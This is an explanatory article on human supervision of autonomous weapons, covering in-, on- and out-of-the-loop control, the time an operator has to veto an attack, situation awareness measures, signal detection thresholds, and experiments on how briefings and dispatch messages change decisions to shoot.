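# Human supervision of several autonomous weapons: how situation awareness and prior information affect decisions to engage targets

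## The supervising operator and the decision to fire

In human supervision of autonomous weapons, a person oversees machines that can find or attack targets and keeps some power to approve or stop what they do. The machines may be armed drones, loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and dive on a target), air-defence batteries, or unarmed vehicles that find targets for others. One operator may oversee several machines at once. Operators rarely see a target directly. They interpret a symbol on a map, a few seconds of video, or a label that software has attached to a blurred shape, using what commanders and engineers have told them beforehand about the enemy and the machine.

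Human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, examines how that earlier information changes the decision to fire. Researchers have used laboratory tasks, shooting simulators and investigations of real shoot-downs. Few of their studies combine several vehicles, deliberately altered information about the enemy and an actual decision to engage, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to an operator supervising four armed drones.

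### One engagement, from detection to effect

Soldiers and defence analysts call the sequence leading to an attack the kill chain. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* divides it into identifying, tracking and engaging a target. Suppose a drone patrolling a road at night films a pickup truck. Software on board compares the truck's shape with its training images and displays the label "armed vehicle, probably hostile" on a screen some kilometres away. The drone follows the truck, proposes an attack, and dives.

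A person can intervene in this sequence at several points. Before take-off, a commander sets the search area and the permitted targets under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom soldiers may use force. While the drone tracks the truck, the operator can study the video and correct the label. When the drone proposes the attack, the operator can approve or refuse it. On some weapons the operator can still call off the attack during the dive, but not in the last moments.

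Designers choose at what point a human decides. Operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the US firm AeroVironment, and gave up control only for the final dive, when the munition could pursue the chosen target even without a data link. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a group of unarmed rescue drones. When a drone has probably spotted a drowning person, the permissions its operator has given it determine whether it starts tracking the person at once and reports this, or waits for a human to confirm the sighting.

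### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the machine may attack only after a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the machine may attack unless a supervising person stops it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine selects and attacks targets without any human input. Human Rights Watch used nearly the same division in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still builds on it.

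Being in the loop differs most from being on the loop when the operator does nothing. An operator in the loop who is distracted, or whose radio link has failed, gives no approval, so the machine does not attack. The likely mistake is a missed engagement, which means holding fire on a hostile target that the rules allowed the operator to attack. If the operator is on the loop, the attack goes ahead without a response, unless the designers have made the machine hold fire when the link drops. The likely mistake is then a false engagement, which means firing on a friendly, civilian or otherwise unlawful target.

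The Pentagon uses different terms. Its 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts any weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human action after activation. That includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override. "Semi-autonomous" weapons engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security matches operator-supervised weapons to the human on the loop and semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop. The match is rough because an operator may select a formation of tanks as a group, and a swarm may arrive twenty minutes later to find that the tanks have scattered. On the strict definition of in the loop, a person has not approved the attack on each tank.

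Usage varies elsewhere too. *Warfare* (2026) treats on-the-loop weapons as semi-autonomous and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that needs a human to select its target. The same machine can also change category without a change to its hardware. The US firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with an operator on the loop, but the firm's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

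The metaphor of a human "in the loop" is also confusing because it can refer to two different loops. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control loop, through which a person directs a machine, from an information loop, through which a person stays aware of what is going on. An operator can be in the control loop, with every attack requiring their click, and still know almost nothing about the targets.

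### What a veto is worth

Suppose the operator in the drone and truck example is on the loop, and the screen announces each attack ten seconds before the drone commits to its dive, after which nobody can recall it. The operator needs three seconds to notice the alert and find the right video window, four to look at the truck, and two to decide and press the stop button, which leaves one second to spare. If the warning is only six seconds, the button still lights up and the operator is still formally on the loop, but the stop command always comes too late. Even a ten-second warning can be too short if a second drone announces an attack during it.

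If the operator instead has a full minute but no video, they see only a dot on a map and the word "hostile", with no way to check whether the label is correct. They can only stop attacks more or less at random or let them through.

Human Rights Watch recognized the problem in 2012, when it counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which deals with software weapons, turns the same idea into a score. Its override scale assigns 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort signal needs a channel that may fail, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. A separate scale measures the time between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible. Both are sensible things to measure, but adding them up is less sensible because a perfect stop button would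 earn credit even if the operator had no time to press it. In the truck example, time, information and the button work more like factors in a product, since the operator has no veto if any one of them is zero.

Speed is also the usual reason for letting an operator veto an attack instead of requiring approval. The Department of Defense's pre-2023 directive let human-supervised weapons select targets other than people for local defence against time-critical attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers. These situations leave the operator the least time to use a veto. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) instead proposes slowing the machine or narrowing what it may do until a human supervisor can keep up. That would help with oversight, but a missile defence system slowed in this way may not respond in time.

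### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

An operator with enough time and a good picture still has to make sense of it. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness, and most of them rely on the model that Mica Endsley, an American engineer, set out in 1995. Its three levels are perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. With the truck, perception means noticing that it has stopped and that two people are lifting something long out of the back. Understanding means recognising that the object is a stretcher, though at a hurried glance it might look like a rocket launcher. Projection means expecting more people to gather around the truck, and knowing that the drone will commit to its dive before they leave.

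The operator needs the same understanding of the machines. Agrawal and colleagues want each rescue drone to explain its decisions on request, giving its reasons and the information it used, so that a supervisor who disagrees can watch that drone more closely or reduce its autonomy. With several drones, this gives one person much more to follow.

The three levels have critics, one of whom, quoted in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), called the concept "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". A rival account, the perceptual cycle, is more relevant to briefings. As summarised in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a person's mental model of the situation creates expectations, the expectations direct where the person looks, and what the person finds changes the model. An operator who has heard that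 the enemy carries launchers in pickups will look for a launcher in the back of the truck, and may well mistake a stretcher under a tarpaulin for one.

Situation awareness is hard to measure because asking about it can change it. The best-tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict and ask what is where, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the scenario. Moens and colleagues, who combined fourteen systematic reviews, report that SAGAT detected the difference researchers had predicted in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These figures are a rough guide, because they depend on the predictions having been right and on studies that did not find the predicted difference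 having been published.

An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the task running while participants answer. It detected predicted differences in only 64% of studies. Surprisingly, it also seems to interfere with the task more than SAGAT's freezes do. Six of fifteen studies found that its questions hurt performance or raised workload, while none of the eleven that checked SAGAT for such harm found any. However, freezing the task is hardly practical in a real operation.

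An easy way to measure situation awareness is to have people rate their own after the task, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Most comparisons found no significant correlation between these ratings and the answers to probe questions. The ratings seem to follow confidence and workload, and people whose task went well may rate their awareness more highly regardless of what they knew. This is a serious defect for research on weapons, because self-ratings will tend to miss the operators of most concern, those who feel well informed but are wrong.

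### How supervisors lose the picture

People who hand a task to a machine often lose track of it, even when all the information is still on the screen. This is usually called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The "loop" refers to information, so a person who is out of it may still have full authority over the machine.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave a navigation task to an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then had the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Fading vigilance, complacency and changed feedback could all contribute to this loss, but the results pointed mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. People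 who watch a program plot a course don't have to work out for themselves where the hazards are. The experiment supports this mechanism, but it involved no weapons, no group of vehicles and no briefing about an enemy, so it can't be used to estimate how much a drone operator's decisions would slow.

Better machines can make this worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) revisit what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice and context its operator has when it needs help. They write about software agents, whose users click through so many permission requests that they stop reading them. An operator in the loop who approves proposal after proposal from a reliable targeting system has a similar job, but the consequences are far worse when a proposal is wrong.

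Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when the operator approves an attack on the truck because it is wrongly labelled "hostile". An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a real launcher drives past unlabelled and the operator does not react, even though it was visible on the video. An operator on the loop can commit a commission error without touching anything, by letting an attack based on a wrong label go ahead.

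### Four things called priming

Priming, in the broad sense, is information given before or during a task that changes how a person judges later evidence. Researchers use the word for at least four different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

*Information about the enemy* is the most familiar kind. For example, a briefing officer might say that half the vehicles on the road tonight are hostile, or that an attack will come from the north. If the statement is true, the operator should use it. *Information about the machine* describes how well it works, for example that the classifier is right nine times in ten or performs badly in fog. This should change how much weight the operator gives to a label, but it may not change what the operator believes about the enemy.

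*Framing* changes the wording without adding facts. "Ten of these hundred vehicles are hostile" and "ninety of these hundred vehicles are harmless" describe the same road, so an operator who fires more readily after hearing one than the other has made a mistake. *Brief cues that act without awareness* differ because operators cannot question a cue they did not notice, whereas they can question a briefing or ask where its numbers came from. In a typical laboratory version, the experimenter flashes a word or picture too quickly for the participant to notice and then checks whether it influenced the next response.

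The distinction also affects what counts as a good result. If operators fire more often after a warning about the enemy, whether this shows bias depends on whether the warning was true and how much it should have changed a sensible person's decisions.

### The threshold for calling a target hostile

Signal detection theory gives a way to work out how far. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) sets out its basic form. Each contact gives the operator some evidence of hostility. Hostile contacts give more on average, but some harmless trucks look more hostile than some that are hostile. The operator sets a threshold, called the response criterion, and judges any contact above it hostile.

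Engaging a hostile contact is a hit, and holding fire on one is a miss. Engaging a non-hostile contact is a false alarm (here, a false engagement), and holding fire on one is a correct rejection. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the operator can tell hostile from non-hostile contacts. In the standard model with two equal bell curves, it is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. (This is different from the "sensitivity" of SAGAT, which is a percentage of studies.) Moving the criterion to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa, but does not change d′.

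Where should the criterion go? Imagine lowering it by a hair. A few more hostile contacts become hits, and a few more harmless ones become false engagements. The best place is where the gain and the loss exactly balance. Solving the expected-value equation in Lynn and colleagues for that point gives a rule about the likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable a piece of evidence is from a hostile contact than from a non-hostile one. The operator should engage when the ratio exceeds

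**(non-hostile share ÷ hostile share) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false engagement) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)**

Suppose an operator with d′ = 2 will see 100 contacts, 10 of them hostile, and the payoffs are equal, so the last part of the formula is 1. A briefing officer wrongly states that half the contacts are hostile. The operator's threshold is then 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the operator fires whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a hostile contact than from a harmless one. With the correct briefing, the threshold would be 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

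| Operator | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False engagements | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears that half are hostile (false) | 1 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Hears that one in ten is hostile (true) | 9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Hears the truth, adjusts only partly | 3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Hears the truth, has a better picture (d′ = 3) | 9 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The operator's eyesight, the screen and the trucks are the same in the top two rows. One sentence in a briefing accounts for nearly thirteen extra false engagements.

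With the true briefing, the operator gets almost four fewer hits than with the false one and lets more than half of the hostile contacts go. No one could do better with this picture and these payoffs, but a commander who counts only destroyed targets would prefer the operator with the false briefing. As the bottom row shows, only a better ability to tell the groups apart both increases hits and reduces false engagements.

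Equal payoffs simplify the calculation, but few people would defend them for a real strike. If a false engagement matters ten times as much as a missed hostile, the threshold rises to 90, and the correctly briefed operator hits about one hostile contact in ten and almost never engages a harmless one. If a miss matters three times as much as a false engagement, the threshold falls to 3, and the results match those of the operator who adjusted only partly to the briefing. Researchers therefore cannot tell from counts of hits and false engagements whether an operator misjudged how many contacts were hostile or was more worried about missing one.

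*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) cites mounting evidence that observers keep shifting their criterion as a task changes. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs an experimenter sets. So a briefing will probably move the operator's threshold, but perhaps not to where the formula puts it. The assumption that d′ stays fixed can also fail. If the perceptual cycle account is right, a briefing that makes the operator look at the wrong part of the picture will reduce sensitivity.

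Experiments also have to estimate d′ from small numbers of targets. An operator who hits ten hostile targets out of ten has a hit rate of 1, which makes the estimate infinite. A common correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of targets, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. With so few targets, the correction can noticeably shift the result.

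A supervisor has to spot the machine's mistakes as well as the enemy, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this monitoring as a detection task. Wrong labels are the signal, and overruling a correct label is a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which is about tests for people who use AI at work, describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. Suppose a classifier gets 10 labels in 100 wrong, and the operator can tell wrong labels from right ones with d′ = 2 and equal payoffs. An operator who knows the true error rate catches 4.6 of the ten on average. One who has heard that the classifier is 99% reliable needs far stronger evidence before overruling it, and catches about one.

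Accepting nearly every label therefore does not prove over-trust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability in the task warrants. If the classifier were right 99 times in 100, an operator who rarely overruled it would be doing the job properly.

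## Experiments on what shooters are told about the enemy

The right response criterion depends on what share of contacts are hostile. A briefing officer may state that share, a radio message may describe one suspect, or the shooter may notice that the last thirty people were all enemies. Researchers have run experiments that vary each of these kinds of information. Participants fired mock guns or pressed a "shoot" button at one target at a time. They made each simulated decision to fire themselves and did not supervise a group of vehicles.

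### When almost everyone is an enemy

Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, tested whether people shoot more friends when most of those they meet are foes. They took the idea from a laboratory task in which participants press a key for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3. Participants have to press on nearly nine trials in ten, so they get into a rhythm and often press at the 3 as well.

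In the first experiment, students with little or no firearms experience walked through the rooms of one floor with an infrared gun and were told to be both quick and accurate. Nine research assistants waited along the route as friends or foes, and only the foes wore hats. All nine aimed at the participant and fired after about a second, so the hat was the only useful clue. Each participant did the task with 11%, 50% and 89% foes.

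Participants shot 3.6% of the friends when foes were rare, 4.8% when half the people were foes, and 23.5% when 89% were. Nobody failed to shoot a foe. However, the analysis covers only seven students, and each met four friends in the 89% condition, so the 23.5% figure is based on about 28 encounters. Some participants also did far worse than others.

The second experiment had thirteen students and was much more tightly controlled. The participant stood in a hallway, facing a doorway almost six metres away. Every four seconds a masked assistant stepped into the doorway for a second and a half, wearing a cap facing forwards (friend) or backwards (foe). This happened 180 times in each condition. The same students also did the digit task on a computer, pulling the gun's trigger instead of pressing a key.

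| Task | Share of foes | Friends shot | Foes missed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock gun, person in doorway | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% | 1,111 ms |
| Mock gun, person in doorway | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1,248 ms |
| Digits on a screen | 89% | 55.4% | 0.4% | 324 ms |
| Digits on a screen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 398 ms |

On the screen, a "foe" was a digit that called for a response. When there were many foes, participants fired about 137 milliseconds sooner and shot a third of their friends. The paper also reports this time difference as 173 milliseconds, which doesn't match its averages. Participants traded accuracy for speed, and those who fired faster tended to shoot more friends, with a correlation of −0.64 between response time and friendly-fire errors.

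The threshold rule explains part of this. When eight people in nine are foes, it makes sense to fire on weaker evidence. But moving the threshold doesn't change d′, which seems to fall here from about 4.5 with few foes to about 3.0 with many. These values come from group averages, and estimates this high are unreliable because they depend on a few errors. Still, the drop fits the explanation Wilson and colleagues prefer, that after many shots in a row firing becomes the default and the effort to stop often comes too late. They don't think participants mistook friends for foes, because a cap is easy to see.

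The paper describes no briefing about the share of foes. Participants apparently learned it by shooting, which limits the result as evidence about briefings. An operator who has just heard that nearly every vehicle on the road is hostile, but has not yet approved an attack, expects foes without having formed a habit of approving attacks.

The habit might develop later. An operator in the loop who clicks "approve" on one correct proposal after another is in much the same position as the students in the hallway. An operator on the loop has the reverse task, since hostile targets need no response and only the rare harmless one does. That resembles the condition with few foes, in which participants hardly ever missed the rare person they had to shoot. A veto may therefore be safer than an approval for this one kind of error, attacking a rare harmless target. But the students concentrated for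 only twelve minutes, so their results are a poor guide to how an operator performs six hours into a shift.

Wilson and colleagues suspect that soldiers might do worse than their participants, because practice makes soldiers faster, and an earlier experiment with the digit task found more errors after practice. Evidence on the effect of danger is mixed. In a study they cite, participants wearing a belt that delivered electric shocks as simulated return fire shot more friends than those without shocks. However, *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* found that military personnel in a friend-or-foe shooting task responded sooner and with less confidence under threat of shock, but told friend from foe as well as they did without it. Unclear images had a larger effect. They made participants worse at telling the two apart and more inclined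 to shoot, so participants engaged more enemies and more friends. Because drone video is often unclear, this may be the more useful result.

### Clues that nobody meant to give

Shooters also learn from the targets. On a practice range, the figure with a gun may have printed scoring rings, because trainees are supposed to hit it, and after some use it has bullet holes too. The figure with a phone may have neither, so a trainee can get a perfect score by looking for rings.

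Biggs, Pistone and colleagues (2021), in *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments during shoot/don't-shoot simulations*, tested this with images of people pointing guns or holding phones. In the first experiment, the cue was scoring rings, which significantly affected participants' responses. The second used bullet holes, to mimic targets that trainers reuse, and the effect was again significant. In the third, the researchers put the marks on hostile and harmless figures equally, so the marks no longer predicted which figures were hostile, and they no longer affected response times. Trainers can therefore avoid the bias at little cost by putting rings and holes on the harmless targets too.

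Participants had good reason to use the rings or the bullet holes in the first two experiments, because these marks did help. Relying on such cues becomes a problem outside the range. A drone operator could learn a similar shortcut from training footage if, for example, all the clips of hostile trucks came from one type of camera or began after the crew had zoomed in. The operator would then score very well on tests because of the shortcut. Such cues are also a problem for research, because they make participants look better at telling hostile from harmless targets than they are.

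### What the dispatcher says

The clearest experiment on information received on the way to an encounter comes from policing. Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, randomly assigned different radio messages to 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. The fullest description of the experiment appeared before the paper, in Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, a reprint from the newsletter of Force Science, a training organisation for which Taylor taught.

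The officers came from 18 agencies in two US states and had served for eleven years on average. Each stood in front of a blank screen with a laser pistol and heard that an unfamiliar man, possibly trespassing, was walking around a house and looking in the windows. A control group of about 100 heard nothing more. Half of the others heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

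The screen then showed a man with a hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he whipped out either a phone, as if to film the officers, or a handgun. These were the results when it was a phone:

| Radio message | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| Nothing about an object | 28% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

The officers were split across three messages and two videos, so each of these percentages is based on roughly fifty officers. The first could easily be off by ten points in either direction by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between it and the others. Taylor varied a factual statement about the enemy, which was false for the officers in the top row and true for those in the bottom row.

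When the man pulled a gun, every officer shot him, whatever the radio had said, so the experiment could show only one of the two harms a wrong message can cause. The other is that an officer who wrongly expects a phone may fire too late. Police1 reports that these officers "shot much later", but only as an informal observation without times. That delay could be fatal on a real street, so the table does not show that dispatchers should always say "phone".

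It would also be unfair to call the 62% irrational, because police officers have reason to believe dispatchers and nobody had told these officers that the message was as likely to be wrong as right. Taylor thinks it is unrealistic to expect dispatchers not to mention weapons, or officers to ignore what they hear, and instead recommends tactics that give officers more time to look.

Mitchell and Flin (2007), however, found no significant difference in decisions to shoot between a "threat" briefing and a "neutral" one before a police firearms exercise. A general sense of danger may matter less than a specific claim about what a man is holding, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020) reports a preliminary analysis of simulator decisions in which the threat in the dispatch message mattered more than the suspect's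 race.

### A head start, or a different reading of the evidence

Taylor's percentages don't show how the message affected the officers' decisions. An officer who heard "gun" may have been leaning toward shooting before the man moved, or may have started out neutral and then seen the dark object in the man's hand as a pistol. Both lower the response criterion in signal detection theory, so counts of hits and false alarms cannot distinguish them. The diffusion model can in principle, because it also uses the time each response takes.

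The model treats a quick choice as a marker drifting between two lines, one for "shoot" and one for "don't shoot". Every moment of looking pushes the marker a little, partly at random, and the person acts when it touches a line. The *starting point* is where the marker stands before the target appears. The *drift* is the average push per moment, which is strong for an obvious pistol and close to zero for a blurry object. A wider gap between the lines represents more caution, since the person collects more evidence before acting. The model also includes the time needed to see the picture and move the finger.

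A marker that starts close to the "shoot" line can touch it after a few chance pushes, so a head start adds mistakes mostly among the fastest responses. A change in the drift acts at every moment, so it adds mistakes among slow responses too. Researchers look for the values that best reproduce both the choices and the spread of response times.

*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) used this model to study the effect of messages about weapons. Participants saw photographs of men holding a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, they saw a short message for two seconds. It always gave the man's race and sex correctly, and on half the trials it also said he was armed. The man had a gun on 75% of the trials where the message said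 he was armed and on 25% of the others. Participants knew that the weapon information was usually but not always right.

The first experiment tested 102 students and 51 police officers. The third tested 118 students and 100 officers, about half of whom received messages. The last column below is calculated from the error rates.

| Participants | Message | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot | d′ |
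|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone | "armed" | 20.2% | 15.9% | 1.8 |
| | no weapon mentioned | 14.7% | 22.0% | 1.8 |
| Third experiment, students | "armed" | 29.2% | 18.9% | 1.4 |
| | no weapon mentioned | 18.5% | 32.9% | 1.3 |
| Third experiment, officers | "armed" | 21.7% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| | no weapon mentioned | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.8 |

After the word "armed", participants shot more unarmed men and missed fewer armed ones, while their ability to tell the two apart (d′) hardly changed. This is close to a textbook shift of the criterion. In the hallway experiment, however, d′ seemed to fall.

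The shift was also surprisingly small. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an observer with a d′ of 1.8 who takes the percentages at face value should shoot 39% of the unarmed men after "armed" and 7% otherwise. The officers in the third experiment shot 22% after "armed" and 13% otherwise. Participants in the two experiments moved their criterion between a fifth and a third as far as this observer should.

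Taylor's officers reacted far more strongly to what they were told, with 62% shooting after one message and 6% after the other. Johnson and colleagues had warned their participants that the information could be wrong, and told them after each trial whether they had chosen correctly, whereas Taylor's officers each faced one man, once. The warning and feedback may have made people more sceptical of the information, which would be useful to know when designing briefings. But the difference may also come from using a man lunging in a simulator rather than a photograph, and nobody has varied these factors separately.

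In the model, the word "armed" changed the drift in both experiments. Evidence from a real gun pushed participants more strongly towards shooting, and evidence from a harmless object pushed them less strongly away from shooting. The two changes were similar in size, as if the word had added the same amount of suspicion whatever the man was holding.

The starting point also moved, but in the opposite direction to the one Johnson and colleagues had predicted. Students and officers who had just read that a man was armed began slightly closer to "don't shoot". The researchers worried that the model might be at fault, so in their second experiment they gave 102 students no messages and awarded them points instead. In one block, students earned 25 points for shooting an armed man and lost only 5 for shooting an unarmed man. In the other, the incentives favoured holding fire. The starting point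 moved towards "shoot" when shooting was better rewarded. This shows that the measure responds to a reason for shooting, but doesn't explain the odd result with messages. The points also changed the drift, so the model's two kinds of bias are perhaps less separate in practice than in theory.

Other work supports interpreting the drift as strength of evidence. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, found that blurring the guns weakened the drift. *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* tested 659 Milwaukee officers with realistic handguns and video scenes. The officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspects behaved non-antagonistically. The study traced this to how officers accumulated evidence and did not find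 an initial bias to shoot. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, officers who received no message started closer to shooting when the man was Black, but their greater caution kept this from showing clearly in their decisions.

Advance information can sometimes help. In the third experiment, students who received no message shot 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed White men. Accurate advance information about race removed this bias.

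For a supervisor, the distinction matters because it affects whether more time helps. If a briefing only shifts the starting point towards "hostile", a longer look will mostly remove the bias. Johnson and colleagues saw this in a simulation, where the effect of a biased starting point shrank towards zero as caution rose. If the briefing changes the drift, the effect of a longer look depends on how clear the image is. A clearly visible stretcher still outweighs the briefing, so looking longer helps. With an ambiguous grey smudge, the briefing may be the only thing pushing the operator towards a decision, and looking longer just makes the operator more certain. These predictions extrapolate from decisions that took about half a second. The model doesn't cover what an operator can do with a full minute, such as reason, ask a colleague or fly the drone around to the other side.

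### Expectations and situation awareness

The shooting tasks measured what people did, but not how much of the scene they understood. Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this understanding in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*. Thirty men in a simulated armoured vehicle searched for enemy vehicles and fired at them. In one part of the study, the researchers told them beforehand what kind of surroundings to expect.

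| Measure | Expecting few enemy vehicles | Expecting many |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT (answers when the simulation freezes) | 79.9 | 71.6 |
| SART (rating of one's own awareness) | 15.5 | 19.9 |
| Shots that hit | 99% | 90% |
| Average time to destroy a target | 47 s | 38 s |

Pei and colleagues report in their discussion that expectations had no significant effect on situation awareness, although they conclude in the abstract that expectations lower it. The design couldn't support that conclusion anyway, because they report no comparison group without advance information. The scenes also differed in how often enemy vehicles appeared and where they could hide, so a busier scene might lower scores regardless of the briefing.

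The men who expected many enemies rated their awareness higher but answered fewer questions correctly, so the two awareness measures disagree. Such a mismatch makes self-ratings very risky in research on weapons, but with data this weak, this one may well be due to chance.

### Training people to doubt the briefing

Military researchers had worried about how expectations affect combat identification long before most of these experiments. *Combat identification* is the process of working out whether a detected object is friendly, enemy or neutral. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2008) argued that improving it takes more than better sensors and recognition skills, because people tend to see what they expect to see. In their example, a pilot who hears that only the enemy is north of a river may fire too soon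 at the first thing that moves there.

Greitzer and Andrews argue that expectations make people look for confirmation, and that stress makes this worse by narrowing attention to the main threat. Under strong emotion, they argue, soldiers begin to search for reasons to fire instead of reasons not to. They draw on a large literature for the effects of stress on attention, but rely mainly on friendly-fire incidents for the combined effect of expectations and stress in combat.

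In 2003, US A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines near Nasiriyah, Iraq. Both American and Iraqi fire hit the Marines, and ten died. In 2002, an American pilot near Kandahar mistook gunfire from a Canadian exercise for an attack on aircraft, dropped a bomb and killed four soldiers.

Expectation is a plausible cause of both, as it is of the error by the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes in 1988. But at Nasiriyah a Marine captain had cleared the pilots to attack the whole area without realising that Marines were in it. The pilots also said that from their height they could make out white pickup trucks but not the Marines' green vehicles. The mistaken clearance and poor view would explain much of what happened there without any special bias. Greitzer and Andrews themselves ask how far researchers should trust such accounts.

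The training they proposed would follow ordinary instruction in recognising targets. Exercises would begin calmly and become more stressful. Trainees would work with incomplete information and meet surprises that contradicted what they had been told, so that they got into the habit of testing assumptions. Afterwards, instructors would review how trainees had gathered information as well as whether they had been right. Trainees would also learn how stress distorts judgement and how to notice it in themselves, and teams would practise staying coordinated under pressure.

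Greitzer and Andrews recommend enough repetition to make skills automatic, because automatic skills hold up better under stress. This fits badly with the hallway experiment, in which Wilson and colleagues blamed automatic trigger pulls for students shooting friendly targets. Repetition would have to teach shooters to check automatically whether a target is hostile before firing. An exercise in which nearly every target is hostile would probably teach them to fire without checking.

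Greitzer and Andrews offered a research agenda but did not test their training programme, and they asked whether better training reduces this kind of bias at all. None of the later studies described here tests the programme either. In *Improving Visual Threat Detection*, the US Army validated a related programme that teaches soldiers to search for threats, manage their attention and reason about what they find. It overlaps with Greitzer and Andrews's proposal but isn't the same.

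*The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation* (Leins, Leonard and colleagues, 2018) also provides some indirect evidence about when soldiers change their minds. Groups of three or four soldiers, 115 soldiers in all, rated the threat in a series of pictures. After the first rating a new clue appeared every six seconds, and one of the clues was especially informative. Groups with deployment experience were more likely than inexperienced groups to stop and reconsider at the right moment, but only in familiar military scenes and not in unfamiliar medical ones. This is discouraging for a programme meant to prepare people for the unfamiliar, although the soldiers had received no special training, heard no misleading briefing and did not shoot at anything.

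A fair test would give both true and false briefings to trained and untrained soldiers. If all the briefings were false, a course that taught soldiers to distrust every briefing would look like a success. The test would not show whether the trainees also held their fire on a real enemy when the briefing was right.

### From one gun to several drones

None of these experiments tested drone operators. *What I don't know can hurt you* comes closest to a remote strike, with written scenarios in which participants judged whether to bomb an enemy when an unidentified bystander would also die. Participants were more likely to assume that the bystander was an enemy than a civilian. A further study stated the exact chance that the bystander was one or the other and measured support for the bombing. This was a manipulated briefing about an enemy, but participants were judging a story and had no video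 to interpret. No published experiment has turned up that varies what working drone crews are told about the enemy and records whether they fire, though armed forces may have run some without publishing them.

The students and police officers also differed from drone operators in having only about a second to respond, often to someone pointing a gun at them. A drone operator is usually in no personal danger and may have more time. Missing a hostile target then does less harm, unless the target threatens nearby troops, so the operator's threshold for firing should be higher. A wrong message might therefore lead to false engagements less often than the 62% in Taylor's simulator.

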